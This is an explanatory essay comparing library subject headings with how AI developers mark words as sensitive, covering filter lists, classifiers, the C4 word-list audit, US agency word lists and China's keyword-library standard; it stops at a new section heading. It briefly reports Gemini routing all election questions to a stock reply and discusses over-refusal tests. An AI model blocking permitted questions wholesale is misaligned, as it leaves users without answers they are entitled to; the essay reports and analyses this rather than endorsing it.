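# Who decides which contested words an AI system treats as sensitive

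## How subject headings and filter lists work

Companies that build AI systems mark some words and topics as sensitive and treat text containing them differently. A developer may delete the text before a model learns from it, block a user's question, withhold an answer or replace it with a fixed reply. People disagree about many of the words marked this way, especially words for groups of people. Libraries have argued over similar choices for more than a century, because a catalogue needs one official term for each subject, and for some subjects every available term offends someone.

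Librarians label material with a controlled vocabulary, a fixed set of approved terms, so that readers can find everything on one subject under one term. AI developers' simplest tool is a filter list, a set of words or phrases that cause a system to remove, block, flag or reroute text containing them.

### One approved term for each subject

Authors write about the same thing in different words. One book on the failed 1961 landing in Cuba has "Bay of Pigs" in its title, another has "Cuban invasion", and a third is in Spanish. If a catalogue filed each book under its own wording, a reader who looked under one phrase would miss the others without knowing it. The Library of Congress guide *Doing Research at the Library of Congress* calls the remedy the principle of uniform heading. Cataloguers choose one term (here "Cuba--History--Invasion, 1961"), put all the books under it, and add cross-references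 under other terms that readers are likely to look up. Keyword search still has the original problem because it finds only records that contain the keyword.

The opposite difficulty is a single word with several meanings. "Guaraní" can mean a people, a language or the currency of Paraguay, so a catalogue separates them with a qualifier in brackets, as in "Guaraní (Paraguayan currency)".

An approved term of this kind is called a subject heading. *Let's Not Homosexualize the Library Stacks*, a history of activism by gay and lesbian librarians, explains that classification, which gives a book the number on its spine, determines where the book is shelved, while headings let readers search the catalogue by topic. A book can have several headings but only one place on the shelf.

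### What a heading record contains

Librarians keep a record for each heading. In May 2026 an outside library proposed a new heading, "Demonstration farms", which the Library of Congress listed for comment in its *Tentative Monthly List 05 LCSH (May 2026)*. The record is short and has most of the usual parts.

| Part of the record | "Demonstration farms" | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Approved term | Demonstration farms | The heading that cataloguers give to books |
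| Cross-references | Experimental farms; Model farms; Pattern farms | Lead from terms that are not approved to the one that is |
| Broader term | Farms | Places the subject in a larger class |
| Scope note | Farms that demonstrate techniques; research centres go under "Agricultural experiment stations" | Marks the border with a neighbouring heading |

Some records also have related terms, which link similar subjects when neither includes the other. On the same list, "Llaneros", the herders of the Venezuelan and Colombian plains, has "Cowboys" and "Gauchos" as related terms.

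Links between terms run in both directions. Librarianship Studies' *Library of Congress Subject Headings* (2017), a guide to the vocabulary, gives the example of "Automobiles". The record for that heading has the line "UF Cars (Automobiles)", where UF stands for "used for", and the entry for "Cars (Automobiles)" has the instruction "USE Automobiles". Similarly, "Lighting" is the broader term for "Exterior lighting", so "Exterior lighting" must appear as a narrower term under "Lighting".

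Cross-references matter most for disputed words. When cataloguers replace a heading, they normally keep the old one as a cross-reference tagged "[Former heading]", so a reader who knows only the old word can still find the new heading. Librarianship Studies notes that cataloguers also make references from words they have decided against using as headings, even when those words are not true synonyms of the preferred heading. A reference can therefore treat two different ideas as one, and a group that regards itself as distinct may find its name redirected to another group's.

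In January 2018 the Library of Congress subject heading file held 342,947 records of headings and subdivided headings, and 362,646 references from unused terms to used ones. The rejected terms outnumbered the approved ones, and all of them still directed searchers to approved headings. Only about 3.5 per cent of the headings had a scope note explaining what they covered. For the rest, a cataloguer has to infer the boundaries from the wording and the neighbouring terms.

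### How one library's list spread

These records belong to the Library of Congress Subject Headings (LCSH), the controlled vocabulary of the United States Library of Congress. Its cataloguers began it in 1898, after the library had moved out of the Capitol into its own building and needed a new subject catalogue. According to Librarianship Studies, they took a list that a committee of the American Library Association had published in 1895, bound it with enough blank pages to triple its size, and wrote in new headings as they needed them for the books they were cataloguing. Hundreds of cataloguers have since added to it under changing policies, so the vocabulary is inconsistent.

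The Library of Congress's list of subject headings became a common standard mainly because it saved other libraries work. In October 1901 the Library began distributing its printed catalogue cards to libraries nationwide. A library that bought a book's card did not have to write its own description, and it adopted the card's subject headings along with the description. According to Chan, a scholar of cataloguing, as more libraries used the cards, they wanted the full list of headings, which the Library of Congress published in parts, finishing in 1914. From the late 1960s, magnetic tape and later computer networks distributed the descriptions and headings faster than the cards had.

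The Library of Congress describes its Subject Headings (LCSH) as "perhaps the most widely adopted subject indexing language in the world". Libraries of every size use LCSH, in many countries and in translation, and it grows by about 5,000 headings a year. Outside libraries can propose headings through a cooperative programme, but staff in Washington review the proposals. Approved words appear in the catalogues of thousands of institutions that had no part in choosing them. Those institutions could choose their own words, but they would have to redo work that the shared records save them.

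### Where filtering happens in an AI system

A language model is an AI system that produces text. It learns from an enormous amount of writing, most of it from the web, and then responds to users' questions or instructions, known as prompts. Developers can filter text at several stages of this process, with quite different effects.

Filter lists can be applied as early as the training data, before the model exists. *9 Ways To See A Dataset* (Orr, 2023) describes how Google engineers built C4, the Colossal Cleaned Common Crawl. They started with one month of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and removed duplicates, placeholder text, nonsense and pages in languages other than English. They also deleted every page containing any of the more than 400 words on a public list of "dirty" and "naughty" words, which engineers at the picture agency Shutterstock had first written to clean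 up search suggestions. About 750 gigabytes of text remained. Google trained its model T5 on it, and C4 later made up 12.5 per cent of the training material for another Google model, LaMDA. Filtering a dataset once can thus affect several models, and their users see no sign of it because no message reports the missing pages.

Filters can also run separately from the finished model. An input filter checks the prompt before the model processes it, and an output filter checks the response before the user sees it. GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers, describes a system that may scan both prompts and responses to detect and block harmful content. When customers connect Copilot Chat to another company's model, the responses still pass through GitHub's servers, where GitHub may filter them. The company that runs a filter therefore need not be the one that trained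 the model.

The last possibility is routing, in which the system identifies the topic of a prompt and sends prompts on certain topics to a refusal or a stock answer. Google did this with elections in 2024. Its chatbot Gemini answered questions about candidates and parties with a fixed reply that suggested a Google search. The model behind Gemini may well have been able to answer them. Routing and input filters withhold an ability that the model has, whereas a filter on training data can keep the model from acquiring it.

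### Word matching, classifiers and written policies

Exact word matching is the oldest way to choose which text a filter acts on, and it takes the least computation. The program compares each word of the text with the list and acts if it finds a match. It ignores the surrounding sentence, so an insult, a quotation of the insult and an article about its history all produce the same result. It also doesn't distinguish between different meanings of a word. Orr opens the essay on C4 with a gallery of birds, plants and other creatures whose names would have been enough to get a page deleted.

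Long pages are also more likely to be deleted than short ones, since one match anywhere is enough. Suppose that one word in every 10,000 on the web is on the list and that such words fall at random. A page of 500 words then has about a 5 per cent chance of deletion, and a page of 10,000 words has about a 63 per cent chance. In practice, listed words cluster by subject, so the true figures will differ, but the rule is still more likely to remove long documents such as histories and court judgments, in which a listed word may occur once in passing. The rule's great advantage is that anyone who has the list can check it. A critic can ask for an entry to be removed and can work out exactly which pages that would restore.

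A classifier is a trained model that scores text for a property such as toxicity. To make one, a developer collects examples, has people or another model label them as toxic or harmless, and trains the classifier to reproduce the labels. The classifier then gives each new text a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and the system acts if the score exceeds a threshold the developer has set. Because the score depends on the whole passage, a good classifier can distinguish text that uses a slur from text that discusses it. But if most of the training examples that mention a group are abusive, the classifier may learn to treat the group's name as evidence of abuse. This error is harder to see than a word on a filter list, and critics cannot ask the developer to delete the name because the disputed choices are in the labels and the threshold, not in a list.

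A developer can also write a policy that describes in ordinary language how the model should handle a topic, and then train the model towards answers that fit it. For example, the policy might require the model to discuss the history of a slur but not direct the slur at anyone. The training shapes what the model writes, including its tone and what it leaves out, without a separate filter to block words. People can read and dispute a published policy more easily than a classifier, but its wording alone does not determine how the trained model will behave in a particular case.

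All of these methods were in use in 2025 and 2026, often together. Microsoft lets customers of its Azure AI service add lists of blocked terms to the built-in classifiers. Meta released Llama Guard 4, a classifier for both prompts and responses, in April 2025. OpenAI publishes its policy for model behaviour as the Model Spec and revised it several times in 2025. Outsiders cannot always tell which method a system uses. For example, GitHub states that Copilot Chat may filter content, but not whether the filter matches words or scores passages.

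### One web page in both systems

A cataloguer who adds a web page on the history of gay people to a library's collection gives it the heading "Gay people", with the subdivision "History". The Library of Congress adopted this heading in November 2023 to replace "Gays", which it kept in the record as a former heading, next to the still earlier "Homosexuals". A reader who types either of the old words can follow the reference to "Gay people" and find the page.

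The change affected a group of related headings. "African American gays" became "African American gay people", and "Gays and sports" became "Gay people and sports". Two new headings, one for gay people and one for gay men, replaced "Gays--Nazi persecution". Very old terms can also remain as cross-references. USI Library's *Gay men*, a record in a university catalogue, has one from "Urnings", a nineteenth-century term.

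Suppose a developer filters training data by exact word matching, and the filter list includes "gay". The program finds the word in the title of the same page and deletes the whole page, including the dates, court cases and names. A model trained on the remaining data may still learn the history from other sources. Orr cites an audit which found that C4 had lost a disproportionate amount of harmless text about LGBT people.

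The filter also differs from the catalogue in that it does not group synonyms. A controlled vocabulary puts "gays", "homosexuals" and "gay people" under one heading, but an exact match on "gay" catches only that word. A page that used "homosexuals" throughout would stay in the data. The filter would then favour the older, more clinical vocabulary over the one many gay people use for themselves, even if nobody intended it to.

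If the developer applied the same list to prompts instead, the page would stay in the training data, and a user who asked about the history of gay people would get a refusal. With a classifier, the outcome would depend on whether the score crossed the threshold.

A subject heading names material so that readers can find it, while a filter usually hides the material it picks out. Some filters only flag text for a person to review. Headings can also do harm. Barbara Gittings, who led the American Library Association's Task Force on Gay Liberation from 1972 to 1986, remembered searching for books on homosexuality under card headings such as "sexual perversion", which were degrading but did lead her to the books.

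## What a list decides when it calls a word sensitive

A word is sensitive when a filter list, classifier or written policy marks it for special treatment. Somebody assigns that status for a particular system and purpose, so a word that one company blocks may be ordinary in another company's product. Developers mark words because they think them offensive, unlawful or dangerous, or because people are arguing about them, and the status alone does not show which reason applied. Lists also omit many words of each kind and include some that fit none of these descriptions.

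### Sensitive, offensive, unlawful, dangerous and disputed

Whether a word insults or upsets people depends on who uses it, to whom and on what occasion. According to the Examining Ethics podcast episode *The Ethics of Swearing* (2025), Rebecca Roache, a philosopher who has written a book on swearing, thinks the shock of swearing does not come from the words themselves at all. If she is right, a filter list can record only somebody's estimate of which words usually offend.

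Whether a text is unlawful often has nothing to do with its vocabulary, and a page full of swearing can be lawful. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes separate steps for copyright and toxic language in preparing the training data for Lucie, a multilingual language model. To respect opt-outs under the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, the developers dropped web addresses that barred Common Crawl's crawler or had no file stating what crawlers may do, so even a politely worded page could be removed. For one of their web sources, they also dropped documents containing toxic words.

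Words that point to dangerous information are mostly technical terms that scientists use every day without upsetting anyone. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a list of keywords as the first step in trying to keep a model from learning facts that might help someone make a biological weapon.

A disputed word, meaning one that people disagree about using, is not necessarily sensitive. For example, the Library of Congress replaced the heading "Gays" with "Gay people", but readers could find the same books under either heading, and neither heading kept any books hidden.

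Some sensitive words are hard to place under any of these descriptions. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) examines whether models behave worse after training on a lot of text about AI turning against people. To remove such text from the training data, the researchers wrote a list with entries like "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator", which became sensitive because of a theory about how such text affects a model. The researchers labelled 529 documents by hand, found 230 that showed AI or other non-human minds in conflict with humans, and aimed for a list that would catch all 230 while removing less than a tenth of the training data. The list also caught technical documents and essays on software, biology and military matters.

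### From search suggestions to training data

The word list that Google used for its C4 dataset began as a filter for Shutterstock's search suggestions. In *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), Shutterstock's engineers give their test for adding a word: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They call the list subjective and say the answer varies between cultures, languages and places, so they have to make their "best guess". They invited anyone to add words, and the list now covers 28 languages.

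A best guess was good enough for that job, because if the list wrongly suppresses a suggestion, a customer can still type the rest of the word and see the pictures.

Shutterstock's engineers had chosen these words to leave out of a menu of suggestions. Google's engineers used the same entries to filter C4, a collection of web pages for training language models. A match had a much heavier consequence there, since one was enough to delete the whole page.

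In July 2022, Orr interviewed one of C4's creators about why the team had used a public list. Nine engineers were developing the model T5, and none of them was responsible for the dataset. They were reluctant to impose their own beliefs about good web content, and Google would not have let them publish their own exclusion list. Using a public list let them leave the definition of harmful content to the people who had written it. The creator called this "the best bad option" and said that the loss of text about marginalised people was "somewhat expected but not intended". Shutterstock's engineers had not been thinking about training data and Google's had avoided judging the words, so nobody in this history considered whether the word "sex" was a good reason to delete a page about medicine.

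Shutterstock's list is no longer maintained, according to the description of a successor, *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*. The successor merges many lists from around the web and has 12,996 English entries, compared with a little over 400 in the original. Its compiler moved 51 common words that are not clearly profane into a separate file, with labels such as "political", "religious", "sexual orientation" and "various meanings". Developers still use the old list, sometimes for quite different purposes. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) used it to search the training data of Apertus, a Swiss language model, for problematic content without deleting any.

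### The argument that filter lists are political

Critics of word filters often say that the lists encode political judgments. Their argument is that a word can have several uses, and a filter list applies to all of them, so it burdens people who use the word in ordinary speech. Choosing who bears that burden is a political judgment, even if the people who wrote the list only wanted to keep out obscenity.

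Many listed words have several uses. *Fietje* (2024), which presents a Dutch language model, prints the developers' list and points out two ambiguous entries. "Zak" is an insult but also the ordinary word for a bag, and "uilskuiken" means both a fool and a young owl. The developers kept both words because they preferred a broad list to a precise one, and said they would refine it later. In English, Cambridge University Press' *George Carlin's Seven Dirty Words (and one part-time dirty word)* notes that "bitch" can belittle a woman but is also a term of endearment between friends.

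Many entries on a list of obscenities are names for sexual acts that rarely occur outside pornography, and the argument doesn't apply to them. It applies to words with a substantial innocent use, and a few very common words of that kind can account for a large share of the deletions.

### Whether a list must treat every use alike

C4's engineers treated every use of a listed word alike because of the rule they chose, but the same list can be used with a less strict rule. In *From Data to Device*, Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (July 2026) described how they built ELMOD, a German and English model small enough to run on a phone. They used the German and English versions of Shutterstock's list, but removed a text only if listed words made up more than 0.5 per cent of it, to avoid losing documents with isolated profanities.

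Under this rule, a 10,000-word court judgment can contain 50 listed words and stay in the data, whereas a single one would have removed it from C4. But the rule still doesn't take meaning into account. If a clinic publishes a 600-word page on sexual health that uses "sex" four times, the program deletes the page because listed words make up 0.67 per cent of it. A threshold protects texts that mention a listed word in passing much better than texts about the subject the word names, which are often the ones that matter most to the people concerned.

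Developers can also change what happens after a match. For a collection of old books from Project Gutenberg, *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (2019) took a list of discriminatory words from Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, and replaced each word with a marker, leaving the rest of the book for the model to read. *Deep Ignorance* used its keyword list only to select documents for closer review. About 92 per cent of the documents in the main training set passed without that review, and a classifier assessed the others in full and could still clear them.

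This step of the argument holds when a single match with the list is enough to delete a document. It holds less well when matches must reach a threshold, and hardly at all when the list only selects documents for review. Critics therefore have to examine the rule for using a list as well as its entries.

### The audit of C4

Outsiders have measured which groups C4's word list affected. *Documenting the English Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared the dataset with a version that had gone through every filter except the word list, which isolated the text that the list removed. The figures describe a single deletion rule applied to web pages collected in April 2019, so they don't measure what models are trained on today. They remain valuable because few developers have since published enough for anyone to repeat the comparison.

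The word list removed about 8 per cent of the documents, reducing the total from 395 million to 365 million. The deleted documents held 42 billion of the 198 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks), or about 21 per cent of the text. The average deleted document had some 1,400 tokens, and the average surviving one about 430. Long documents were more likely to be deleted, as one would expect when a single match is enough to delete a document.

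Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 pages the list had deleted and had a program sort them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters were largely sexual, and they held 31 per cent of the pages. Other clusters concerned science, medicine, health, law and politics. Defenders of such lists say that they mostly catch pornography, but most of the deleted pages were outside the sexual clusters. Some of those pages may well have been unpleasant in other ways.

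The defenders have a stronger case on pages about gay people. The auditors searched for 22 kinds of reference to identity, covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and found that words for sexual orientations had the strongest association with deletion. They then read 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 50 that mentioned "gay", and found that 22 per cent and 36 per cent, respectively, were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the deleted pages in these samples were therefore the kind of material the engineers wanted to remove, though with samples this small, either percentage could be off by more than ten points. But if a third of deletions on a subject are mistakes, a dataset of this size loses a great many harmless pages. Several of the harmless pages in the samples dealt with same-sex marriage and dating. Such pages can be deleted even if they contain no slurs,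 because "sex" is on the list.

The audit also covered dialect. Nobody can identify who wrote millions of web pages, so Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates from a document's wording which variety of American English it is in. Another team had trained the model on 60 million tweets, using census data on the places the tweets came from.

| Variety of English, as estimated | Share of documents the list removed |
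|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

After filtering, the model assigned 97.8 per cent of the remaining documents to White-aligned English and 0.07 per cent to African American English. The gap between removal rates of 42 and 6.2 per cent is very large, but the method may exaggerate it. The model learned from tweets, which differ from web pages. If profanity was more common in the tweets it associated with African American English, it may also assign some pages to that dialect because they contain the profanity that gets them removed. Even with a generous allowance for this, the figures support the claim that the list affects dialects unevenly, and the auditors recommended against using blocklists to build datasets from the web.

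### Seven filters on the same text

An audit of one dataset cannot show whether the fault lay with Shutterstock's list or with filtering in general. To study filtering more broadly, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted the developers' methods into eight groups, including word lists, classifiers and the use of trusted sources such as Wikipedia. They then ran seven filters on the same text and counted which people the filters removed.

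The researchers took five samples of roughly 100,000 English documents each from Common Crawl's August 2024 collection. A program found people's names in these documents and matched them to a database of 10.8 million people, drawn mainly from Wikidata, that lists each person's gender and origin. The researchers divided the people into Western and post-colonial groups, and counted minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans, as post-colonial. The average sample had about 128,000 mentions of people, two thirds of them of Western men.

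Two of the filters were word lists, one from Shutterstock and the other a hate speech lexicon derived from the Hatebase database. The researchers discarded any sentence that contained a listed term. Three more filters were toxicity classifiers. The last two kept documents that resembled a standard of good writing, either Wikipedia or OpenWebText (a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved), and did not screen for harm. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed.

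| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase lexicon | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (classifier) | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText (classifier) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (classifier) | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
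| Resemblance to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier's numbers show that word lists and classifiers usually remove mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. Their conclusion that this always happens is too strong. The Hatebase lexicon removed 0.5 per cent of the mentions of Western women and 0.6 per cent of those of post-colonial men. Perspective removed mentions of post-colonial women at the same rate as mentions of men, and its higher rate for Western women amounts to four or five extra mentions in a sample. Shutterstock's list, FastText and profanity-check clearly removed mentions of women at a higher rate. The two resemblance filters removed far more text than the others, and removed more of the mentions of men than of women.

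Part of the gap has to do with pornography. Among Western women in the samples, the harm filters removed pornographic actors most often, although that is not one of the group's five most common occupations. For men, the occupations removed most often were much the same as the most common ones. The researchers accept that removing such material is not necessarily bad, but they argue that it makes some kinds of women scarcer in the data, and that a developer who sees only the total removed would not notice.

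The two word lists differed in what they caught. The most common matches for Shutterstock's list included "sex", "porn" and "nude", while those for the Hatebase lexicon were "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white". Some of these terms have obvious innocent uses. A sentence that says whom a named person is "married to" is most likely biography, and one with the word "slave" may well be about history.

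The lists also affected groups differently. With Shutterstock's list, post-colonial men lost less than Western men, and post-colonial women less than Western women. With the Hatebase lexicon, post-colonial men and women both lost more than their Western counterparts. A developer who picks a list aimed at obscenity over one aimed at racial abuse therefore changes which people appear less in the model's training data, and could easily do so without knowing it.

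The study counts only people well known enough to be in Wikidata, so it cannot detect the loss of a page about gay couples or African American neighbourhoods that names nobody famous. The researchers also did not train any models, so they did not measure the effect on a model's answers. They deleted only the offending sentence, whereas C4's rule would have deleted the whole page, so the percentages for Shutterstock's list probably understate what that rule would remove.

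### Whether classifiers have made word lists obsolete

Developers still use word lists, mainly because they take little computation to run. This weakens the other common defence, that the argument is out of date because developers now use classifiers. Gold and colleagues ran their list at an early stage for that reason. In *Deep Ignorance*, the word list reduced the classifier's work so much that classification took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training the model. The two methods work well together, and Chinese standards for generative AI also call for keyword lists.

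In Stranisci and Hardmeier's figures, all three classifiers removed under 1 per cent of the mentions of every group, so switching from lists to classifiers would remove much less text. But the losses would not be more evenly shared. Shutterstock's list removed mentions of Western women at 1.8 times the rate for Western men, while the ratio was 3 for FastText and more than 4 for profanity-check.

Classifiers also differ in what they flag as harmful. Of the sentences that FastText flagged, profanity-check flagged only 35.8 per cent. So choosing a classifier, like choosing a word list, means choosing which kinds of harm to flag, but a classifier has no list of entries that the developer can check first.

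Outsiders increasingly cannot see how developers filter harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the developers of the earliest models they surveyed, such as BERT, paid little attention to harmful text in training data. Developers of a second group of models published both their filtering methods and the results. More recent reports tend to be vague, and the survey lists ten models whose reports mention no filtering method for harmful text, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. In its report on the Gemma models, Google says only that it used "both heuristics and model-based classifiers". Exceptions include the Dolma and RefinedWeb datasets. Researchers were able to audit C4 because Google had released the code that produced the dataset, and they could run it with the word filter turned off.

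### When choosing a filter is a political judgment

Many decisions that harm some groups more than others are not political. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) reports that C4's engineers also deleted every page containing a curly bracket, because the character is common in code and rare in ordinary prose. The rule removed many pages about programming, yet nobody describes it as political, because programmers were not in a dispute over their place in society that losing those pages could affect.

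Losses that fall along lines of sexual orientation, race or sex are different because people already argue about how institutions should treat these groups. A developer who accepts such losses is judging how much they matter compared with a cleaner dataset. Others could reasonably weigh the two differently, and the people affected have no part in the decision. This can fairly be called a political judgment, even if the developer has no political motive. C4's team wanted a dataset clean enough for T5 to do well on standard tests. Removing pages on same-sex marriage would barely affect scores on those tests, so the team had little reason, by its own measure, to see a problem.

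The team used Shutterstock's list unchanged, hoping to keep their own opinions out of the dataset, but in doing so they adopted another company's guesses and made the consequences of a wrong guess much worse. Orr's interview supports a more modest claim than some critics make. The engineers did not intend to silence anybody, and they would have preferred to curate carefully by hand if they had had more time and staff.

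Leaving the text unfiltered would not have been neutral either. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a report for Mozilla, Baack (2024) explains that Common Crawl deliberately keeps hate speech in its archive so that researchers can study it. A model trained on the unfiltered archive may reproduce the abuse, and the targets would include many of the groups whose harmless pages a word list deletes. Baack argues that no version of the data can serve as a neutral default and recommends a greater variety of filtered versions. He also discusses labelling harmful text and leaving it in, so that a model can learn to recognise it.

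The argument therefore holds more narrowly than people usually claim. It applies only when a listed word has common innocent uses, the rule ignores those uses, and the resulting losses follow divisions that people already dispute. Many entries on Shutterstock's list have no common innocent uses, but "sex" meets all three conditions.

### The same words on lists with opposite aims

In 2025, word lists appeared in the United States government with a purpose nearly opposite to that of a hate-speech filter. President Donald Trump had ordered an end to federal diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, and agencies began looking for text connected with them. *'Tribal,' 'climate,' 'discrimination,' 'hate speech' among words disappearing in new Trump administration* (Yourish, Daniel and colleagues, 2025), a New York Times report, collected hundreds of words that agencies had flagged to limit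 or avoid. The words came from memos, official and unofficial guidance, and other documents.

The reports did not come from a single official list. According to Metro Weekly, agencies had not banned every word, and many had only advised staff to avoid certain words so they wouldn't trigger a review. PEN America, which defends free expression, compiled its own list from press reports, including terms such as "abortion" and "women". It kept expanding the list, from more than 250 terms to more than 350, despite denials from the White House. The reported words include terms used by opposing sides of an argument. blue News' *Trump administration classifies 200 words as "undesirable"* (2025) mentions both "feminism" and "biological woman", a phrase more common among critics of transgender rights.

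Some people began to filter their own writing. A researcher at the Department of Veterans Affairs, whom MPR News (2025) identifies only as K, said colleagues were passing around lists of words to avoid, including "women", "female", "gender" and "underserved". A study that compares men and women is hard to report without those words. K was leaving out important details to keep the work from being flagged, and hoped the result was still accurate.

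The best-documented case began on 26 February 2025, when the Pentagon ordered the armed services to remove material promoting diversity from their websites by the following Wednesday. *Pentagon flags 26,000 images for removal in DEI purge* (Copp, Baldor and Vineys, 2025) describes a database of images marked for deletion, which the Associated Press obtained. Most of the images showed women or members of minorities, including people who were the first to reach some position in the forces. But the database also included photographs of the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and of service members whose surname was Gay. Pictures of a dredging project in California were marked apparently because an engineer named Gay was in them, and a photograph of biologists seemingly because the caption said they were recording the weight, size and gender of fish.

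The reporters inferred these reasons from the images and captions, and nobody at the Pentagon confirmed how the services had searched, but it is hard to think of another explanation for why the fish image was flagged. The Pentagon's spokesman, John Ullyot, said that wrongful removals were rare and that the department told the services to correct them. Many of the flagged images were still online when the article appeared. Lack of staff probably contributed to the mistakes. The Marine Corps had one civilian available for the work, who had identified at least 10,000 images, too many to study carefully in the time allowed. C4's engineers had given a similar reason for not curating their data by hand.

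Several words, or close variants of them, appear on lists with these opposite aims. "Sex" is on Shutterstock's list and among the words that blue News reports. The hate-speech lexicon includes "blacks", and Metro Weekly reports "Black" among the agencies' flagged terms. The lists overlap because people use the name of a group when they abuse it, when they defend it, and when they belong to it and write about their own lives. Searching by word for one of these kinds of text also finds the other two. An official looking for praise of diversity and an engineer looking for racial abuse can therefore choose similar words and delete many of the same pages.

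## Who writes the lists that AI systems use

Companies that build AI systems create most of the lists, classifiers and policies that mark words as sensitive. Governments rarely choose the words themselves, but they may require companies to keep a list that covers certain categories, as China does, or set conditions for the systems they buy, as the United States does.

People arguing about who controls a list often confuse four roles. Ordering a list means requiring somebody to have one, and perhaps setting the categories it must cover. Writing it means choosing the entries or, for a classifier, the labelled examples. Applying it means running it on real text and deciding what happens after a match. Answering for its errors means having to explain, correct or pay for them, whether the list blocked harmless text or let harmful text through. For C4, Shutterstock's engineers wrote the list and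 Google's engineers applied it, but nobody had ordered it and nobody had to answer to the owners of the deleted pages.

| Case | Who orders | Who writes | Who applies | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot in China | The state, which also sets the categories | The company providing the service | The same company | The company, to regulators; users can complain to it |
| Model sold to a US federal agency | Nobody orders a word list, but the government sets principles for the model | The developer | The developer, and sometimes a reseller with its own filters | The contractor, to the agency that bought the model |
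| A developer's own published policy | The developer | The developer | The developer, and its customers within limits it sets | The developer, with few outsiders able to compel it |

### China's standard for keyword libraries

China's government has published detailed instructions for making a list in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Two state bodies issued the standard, and some forty organisations helped to draft it, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so some of the companies that have to keep the lists helped to write the rules for them. The standard is mainly for public services that could shape opinion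 or mobilise people, and it supports the officials who register and test those services.

An appendix sorts the risks into 31 types. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values". These include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting separatism and harming the national image, as well as terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, regional origin, gender or health. The other fourteen cover commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, violations of other people's rights such as defamation, and inaccurate or useless answers in demanding fields like medical information. Some types are very broad. A company has to guess, for example, whether officials would see an ordinary criticism of a government policy as harming "the national image".

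A second appendix describes four collections that an assessment of a service relies on.

| Collection | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Updated at least | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 entries | 200 for each "core values" risk, 100 for each discrimination risk | Weekly | None |
| Questions that test for harmful answers | 2,000 | All 31 risks, with 50 questions for each "core values" or discrimination risk and 20 for each of the others | Monthly | At least 90% of answers free of the risks |
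| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 20 for each "core values" or discrimination risk | Monthly | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 20 for each of 13 topics, including China's system, history, ethnicity, gender and health | Monthly | At most 5% refused |

The standard contains no keywords. Its duties fall on the company that provides the service, so in practice the company's staff or their suppliers choose the words, and they have a lot of freedom. The category minimums for the keyword library add up to only 2,500 entries (8 × 200 plus 9 × 100), which leaves at least 7,500 that the company can distribute as it likes. Two companies could meet the standard with quite different libraries, and outsiders would have trouble comparing them because companies don't have to publish their keywords. Companies do have to tell users about the service's limitations,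 the personal information it collects and, in summary, the models and algorithms it uses.

Companies can use the keywords at every stage of the system. They must filter all training data, using methods that include keywords, classifiers and manual checks, and reject any source in which more than 5 per cent of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy". They must also check what users type, and they suspend service to anyone who repeatedly enters such material, under a rule they must announce in advance. For a model that runs on a phone or other device, the company must build in a module that reviews its output with tools such as keyword libraries, and update the library when the device is online.

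### Questions a Chinese model must answer

The questions that a model must not refuse are meant to stop companies from blocking whole subjects as a precaution. A chatbot that refused every question about Chinese history, for example, would fail. The standard's main text requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to draw out illegal or unhealthy content, and to answer all others.

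The model's answer may still not be frank, because it has to avoid the 31 risks and the company must work to bring the model's answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". A user who asks about a disputed event may well get the official account.

The test would also probably miss a company that blocks a single subject, such as one minority, though it would catch one that blocks very widely. An assessor draws at least 300 of these questions at random and passes the model if it refuses no more than 5 per cent, which is 15 out of 300. If the full set has 500 questions and 20 concern ethnicity, the minimum for a topic, a model that refused all 20 and answered everything else would refuse about 12 questions in a typical sample of 300 and would usually pass.

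It is uncertain how far companies must follow these figures. The standard's GB/T prefix marks it as recommended, and both appendices are labelled "for reference". The main text includes the duties to filter training data and refuse extreme questions, but not the figure of 10,000 keywords. A company that wants officials to approve its chatbot still has a good reason to meet that figure. According to CSET, it is unclear how far the stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

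### The United States order on "woke AI"

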